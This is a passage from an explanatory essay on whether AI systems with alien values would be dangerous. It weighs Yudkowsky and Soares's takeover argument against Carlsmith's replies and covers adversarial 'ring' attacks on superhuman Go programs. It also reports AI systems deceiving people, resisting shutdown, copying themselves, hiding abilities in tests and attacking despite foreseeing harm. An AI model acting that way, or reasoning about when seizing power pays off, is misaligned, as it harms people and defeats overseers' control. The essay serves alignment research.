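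This search requires access to the model, because the numbers mean something only in relation to it. Other methods examine the student after training. Egan and colleagues fine-tune copies of a model on several tasks from the same teacher and look for a direction of change that all the copies share. They could identify animal preferences without knowing in advance what to look for, but their method always returns some direction, so a person still has to check whether it represents a trait.

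Researchers have tested these tools mostly on simple traits that they planted themselves, often with a prompt of a few sentences. A value that shows only in rare situations, such as loyalty to a particular government, might be much harder to recover. Developers can still record which model wrote or selected their training data and test that model for unwanted traits, since the examples may look harmless to a reader.

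## Would values built on such features be unsafe?

A student model that picks up a fondness for owls from lists of numbers has acquired it in a very strange way, but the fondness is harmless. Defenders of step 4 of the argument therefore have to explain why values that depend on alien features would be dangerous. Most of the disagreement is about how a system would use its values. Flaws in a value may never matter if the system only consults it when a choice comes up, but they could matter a great deal if the system searches for whatever satisfies the value most.

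### The argument for danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known case for danger in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Joe Carlsmith criticizes it in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which he wrote shortly before he was due to start work at Anthropic. Going by his account and the passages he quotes, the argument runs roughly as follows:

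1. Many different sets of drives would produce the behaviour that training rewards, so a trained system probably ends up with a tangle of strange ones.
2. In situations unlike the training cases, these drives no longer lead to what the developers wanted.
3. A superintelligent system would constantly be in such situations, because it would have so many new options.
4. Among many drives, at least one is likely to be open-ended, so the system could always get slightly more of what it wants by using more matter and energy.
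5. Such a system could take what it wanted, and the world that best satisfies its drives would contain almost nothing that people value.

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it gave them a liking for sex and high-calorie food. Those likings helped people leave descendants until they invented condoms and ice cream. Someone who had studied only early humans would have had trouble predicting either invention.

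In his post on alien concepts, Krueger adds the premise that people generally can't predict how a system will misbehave on adversarial inputs. His conclusion is weaker than the book's because he was asking what would justify trusting a system. A system could turn out to be safe even if nobody had good reason beforehand to think it was.

Carlsmith has doubts about the comparison with evolution. Until recently people had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't have made them care about it directly. A language model learns what "honesty" and "harm" mean during pretraining, before developers start to shape its behaviour. It could understand these concepts without caring about them, but he thinks training is more likely to build motives out of them because the model already has them.

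He also denies that one open-ended drive is enough to make a system seize power. That depends as well on how good its permitted options are, how much it dislikes the means and how much it fears failing. To put made-up numbers on this, let a successful attempt be worth 10 more than the best permitted option, and a failed one 5 less. With a 20% chance of success, the attempt is worth

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2,

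so the system wouldn't try it even if it had no scruples at all. With a 99% chance it is worth 9.85, and only a very strong aversion would stop it. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume something like the 99% case. He doesn't think this has to be true of systems of intermediate ability, whose options developers can still restrict.

Despite these objections, he finds it quite plausible that AI systems will have strange motives, and his main reply assumes they will.

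### How much error can a value tolerate?

Carlsmith's main comparison is with image classifiers. They are fooled by adversarial examples that don't fool people, which suggests that they process pictures in an alien way, but he considers them reliable enough for real use, including on pictures unlike their training data. A network that sorts cat photographs can do its job without matching human judgment on every possible picture, as long as it correctly classifies enough of the ones it is given.

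He extends this to values with an invented concept, "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Suppose one AI system values honesty and another values schmonesty. If the first is safe because it refuses to lie to gain power, the second may be safe too, as long as schmonesty also rules out those lies. People's concepts of honesty also differ in unusual cases, and people don't conclude from this that everyone else is dishonest.

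The comparison works better for some changes than others. In experiments by Mouton and colleagues, an ordinary tissue-slide classifier was usually right on clean images but usually wrong on degraded ones. Carlsmith says he is no expert on this evidence, and he agrees that a system able to destroy the world would have to meet a radically higher standard than an image classifier.

He also argues that the motives most important for safety are motives to refuse. A system with such a motive checks whether each action involves, for example, lying or resisting shutdown, and rejects it if so. This resembles classifying a picture as a cat or not a cat. Using a value as a goal is more like producing the most cat-like image possible, which he suspects requires a much more accurate concept. He adds that errors in the two kinds of motive have different consequences, because almost any long-term goal gives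 a system some reason to acquire power, whereas the most schmonest available action might be peculiar but have nothing to do with power.

### Do good cases count as much as bad ones?

Carlsmith argues that people who treat incidents such as the erratic behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard should also treat the rarity of such incidents as evidence that it is easy. He complains that people worried about alignment often don't.

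This is right as a rule about evidence, but how much one learns depends on what each theory predicts. Suppose one theory says an assistant will behave well in 99.9% of ordinary conversations and a rival theory says 99%. One good conversation hardly favours either. A thousand in a row favour the first by a factor of

(0.999 / 0.99)^1000 ≈ 8,500.

But Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst trouble in situations unlike ordinary use. If their theory also predicts 99.9% for ordinary conversations, the factor is 1, and no number of good conversations will help us decide between the theories. For the same reason, a chatbot's embarrassing behavior is weak evidence about a superintelligent system. The most useful evidence would come from unfamiliar situations in which the theories make different predictions. Carlsmith wants much more research that trains systems on one set of cases and tests them on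 another.

### One bad option in a million

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack Davis considers an AI system that uses a function to judge whether an action looks good. He argues that even if the function is nearly always right about natural inputs, it isn't safe to let it guide an enormous search, because the search may find highly unnatural options on which the function behaves quite differently.

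A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that one option in a million is harmful, but the system gives it a higher score than any good option. If the system makes 1,000 ordinary decisions, each about a single proposal, the chance that it ever meets such an option is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000 ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose it searches through 100 million options and takes the one with the highest score. The search will meet about

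100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100

of the harmful options. Since they outscore everything else, the system will almost certainly pick one of them. Its values and its error rate are the same in both cases.

The calculation assumes that errors are as common among the options in the search as among ordinary proposals. They may be more common if the search strays far from the kinds of plans people make, and rarer if it stays close to them. The calculation also assumes that the overrated options are harmful and that the system can carry them out. A plan with an absurdly high score could be useless but harmless, like a picture of static that a network classifies as a bagel.

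The size of the errors matters even more. Suppose the options' true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each score adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, an option's true value is 80% of its score. The top-scoring option has a true value of about 2.9 in a search of 1,000 options and about 5.1 in a search of 100 million. The best option in the larger search is worth about 5.7, so the errors lose the system about 0.6, much less than the 2.2 it gains from the larger search. A large search is dangerous only if some errors are rare and huge. Adversarial examples such as the altered panda show that image classifiers make errors of this kind.

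Testing on random cases may not reveal such errors. Davis describes an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two spheres in a high-dimensional space, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 10 million new ones. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid with most of its axes too short or too long, so it had to misclassify some points on the spheres. A perfect score on 10 million random cases shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3 in 10 million. A search through 100 million options could still include up to about 30 errors.

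### What a second check can do

The calculation also assumes that nothing else checks the system's choice. Carlsmith's motives to refuse would be such a check, and they could prevent most of the danger even if they were quite imperfect. Suppose the system also has a rule against harmful actions that misses one harmful option in 10,000, and that these misses are independent of the errors in its scores. Of the 100 harmful options in the search, only 0.01 on average would get past the rule, so there is about a 1% chance that the system picks one.

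But this protection weakens as the system searches more options. Among 10 billion options, one harmful option would get past the rule on average, and the chance that the system finds at least one rises to about 63%. Carlsmith calls a version of this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor". If developers give a system a motive not to lie, it may find a way to gain power that doesn't involve lying. He points out that this would be a problem even if the system's concept of lying were perfectly human.

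The rule also helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the scores, which could easily happen if both come from the same training. It needs enough weight that the system's other aims don't override it, but not so much that the system becomes too cautious to be useful. Too little weight may have been the problem with Claude Mythos 5, which often attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people.

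### Do today's systems search like this?

A chat assistant that writes a single plan does very little searching through alternatives. It samples the plan from patterns it learned from human text, so the plan will usually resemble ones that people have made. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggested that optimists would take comfort from how well this kind of sampling works in practice. Image generators, for example, can produce convincing pictures of things that never appeared in their training data. But the commenter agreed that the danger from much more capable systems comes from something other than this kind of sampling.

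Another commenter pointed out that the difference between sampling and searching disappears if someone keeps only very rare samples. Random button presses in a video game might have less than one chance in 10^100 of beating even the first opponent, so asking for a random run that does beat the opponent is the same as asking for a very well-optimized one. A third commenter added that a model's training would have contained almost no information about runs that rare, so the model may not represent them accurately.

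Reinforcement learning is also a kind of search, since it favours the highest-scoring of many answers. If one answer in a million is badly overrated, a run with 100 million answers would contain about 100 of them. Training could strengthen whatever produced those answers, and the finished assistant might then give similar ones without searching.

The answer may also depend on how one looks for the option a model rates highest. Carlsmith notes that current models produce quite reasonable cats when people ask them in words for the most cat-like image possible. He leans towards using gradients instead to find the image that a network is most confident is a cat, because asking may not reveal what a model rates highest, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them. Networks confidently label some images that look like static to people, which suggests that this test could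 find an image that doesn't look like a cat to us.

### Can training remove the errors?

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange on this question. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learned, and thought no practical amount of extra computing power would remove them by itself. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most pictures correctly. With enough of both, he thought, adversarial training would probably work. In 2024, Davis cautiously leaned towards Christiano's view, because the changes that affected how Gaziv and colleagues' robust networks classified pictures also affected how people classified them.

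A commenter doubted that adversarial training could be extended to values. It requires a set of permitted changes and the correct answer for each changed input. For pictures, researchers can assume that a tiny change doesn't alter the correct label. But a superintelligent system could change the world in almost any way, and nobody has a list of correct verdicts on the results. Developers could ask people to judge them, but this would be slow and expensive, and the people might be wrong.

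### The weak spot in superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether great skill or extra training removes such errors, because its rules settle who has won. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacking program trained to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. It won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker wasn't good at Go, but it won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

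In the usual form of the attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring, and KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late. The project's page *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other superhuman programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In one, KataGo's developers had already added positions with such rings to its training. In another, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. Each defence worked against the attacks used in its training, so the researchers trained new attackers. The table shows how often the new attackers won. Its last column shows how many steps of lookahead the defending program used before each move; 64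 are enough to make KataGo superhuman.

| Defending program | New attack | Attacker's wins | Look-ahead steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |

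Training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The ring attack beat this program too. The researchers suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that learns only from games against copies of itself may never come across a weakness that both sides share.

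These results suggest that a system won't lose its exploitable errors simply by becoming very good at its task. But they aren't evidence of alien features, since lacking a familiar concept can also leave a dangerous gap. Tseng and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to represent the ring, a feature that amateurs learn easily. To a person, the new attacks differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to counter.

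Looking further ahead often helped the defender. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's site, reports that the separately trained attacker's wins fell from 81% to 4% when the defender's look-ahead rose from 512 steps to 4,096. This seems to contradict the idea that more search makes errors worse. Search probably helped because the rules of Go correct the program's judgement. If it looks far enough ahead, it reaches positions in which its stones have been captured. A system that searches for plans using its own values has no such check on those values, so it could predict a bad plan's consequences perfectly and still rate the plan highly.

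The Go-analysis service AI Sensei reports that since those tests KataGo has gained transformer networks, which play considerably better and misread fewer complicated fights. But the ring attack worked against the earlier transformer program, so neither the new design nor the greater strength is a good reason to think the weakness is gone.

A human victory over KataGo in July 2026 has little bearing on this. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, the first human to defeat KataGo, although human experts had already beaten it with the ring attack. Shin won two of three games under favourable conditions. The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (信報財經新聞, 2026) reports that in the deciding game he had a two-stone head start, which gave him a 99% chance of winning at the outset, and five hours to think,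 while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. The newspaper describes a contest over territory without fierce midgame fighting, which doesn't sound like a ring attack.

### Do human values have adversarial examples?

If people's values also fail on specially chosen inputs, such failures can't be what makes a value alien. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggested that people's values might fail this way, citing the altered photographs that changed what people saw. Those photographs affected vision, but wording can similarly affect choices. Tversky and Kahneman's participants were much less likely to choose the same rescue programme when its description mentioned deaths instead of lives saved, though many of them would presumably have agreed that the wording shouldn't matter.

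This doesn't show that people's values have errors as large as those of image classifiers. Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain, so nobody has searched human values for their worst cases the way researchers search networks. Carlsmith isn't sure how human the results of such a search would look.

He makes a related point about the claim that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless world if a system pursues them hard enough. The usual arguments for this claim would also apply to the small differences between two people's values, or between one person's values at 20 and at 50. So either the arguments prove too much, or we should also worry about giving any one person unlimited power. He accepts that AI systems differ from people much more than people differ from one another.

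People have some protection from their own errors because they consider few options, can sleep on a decision, and may hear objections before they act. One commenter argued that people cope with new situations by reflecting, experimenting and telling each other what they have learned, rather than because their visual systems are well prepared for them. A single AI system that searches quickly and acts alone would have less of this protection, and so would a person who let such a system search for whatever that person would approve of. Even a perfect copy of human judgement therefore wouldn't make it safe to search an enormous number of options.

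### Strange goals or familiar ones?

AI systems have deceived people, resisted shutdown, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and hidden their abilities in tests. Carlsmith observes that they mostly did so for reasons people can understand. They were trying to finish a task, to be helpful or prevent harm, or to play a recognizable character. Some may have come to value survival or power for its own sake, which is also a familiar motive. He knows of no worrying case of a system misbehaving to pursue a long-term goal that seemed truly alien, though he warns that this could change quickly. The villainous characters that models adopt after training on insecure code are also recognizable.

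One reply is that familiar cases are easier to find. Researchers usually search for failures they can describe, and they may dismiss a strange one as a glitch. For example, the first study of emergent misalignment left incoherent answers out of its count. Suppose investigators recognize 90% of the cases with a familiar motive but only 10% of those with a strange one. If 95 of 100 known cases have a familiar motive, then counting the unrecognized cases too, there would be about 106 familiar cases and 50 strange ones, so roughly a third of all cases would be strange. Carlsmith mentions serious selection effects in research on models' internal concepts, but not when he discusses misbehaviour.

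The reply has less force for the most dangerous behaviour. If a system copied itself to another server or tried to disable its monitoring, people would notice whatever its motive was, and they would have a case they couldn't explain. The lack of such cases is some evidence that strange goals don't yet drive this kind of behaviour, though it is weaker evidence about systems that are good at hiding what they do. Carlsmith himself says that some published chains of thought from tests for scheming are creepy and give him a sense of a "strange, alien mind".

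### Where the two sides agree

Carlsmith concedes that alien motives are harder to predict. If developers knew that a system used the human concept of honesty, they could guess how it would act in a new situation by asking what an honest person would do. If it used schmonesty instead, they would have to rely on tests. He also thinks alien motives could lead a system to fake good behaviour during those tests. He thinks his comparison with image classifiers doesn't cover this case, because a classifier doesn't try to mislead anyone about how it will perform later.

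His optimism is mainly about systems of intermediate ability. He suggests that developers make a system more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it such an opportunity. The system might then never suddenly face situations unlike anything in its training. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that greater intelligence leads to such situations because it creates new options.

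Carlsmith largely shares their alarm about systems smarter than people. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives to stop such a system from seeking power over humans, although he is more hopeful than they are that this could work. He wants to use intermediate systems to find ways to build later ones whose motives people can understand and control, so that nobody has to take that risk.
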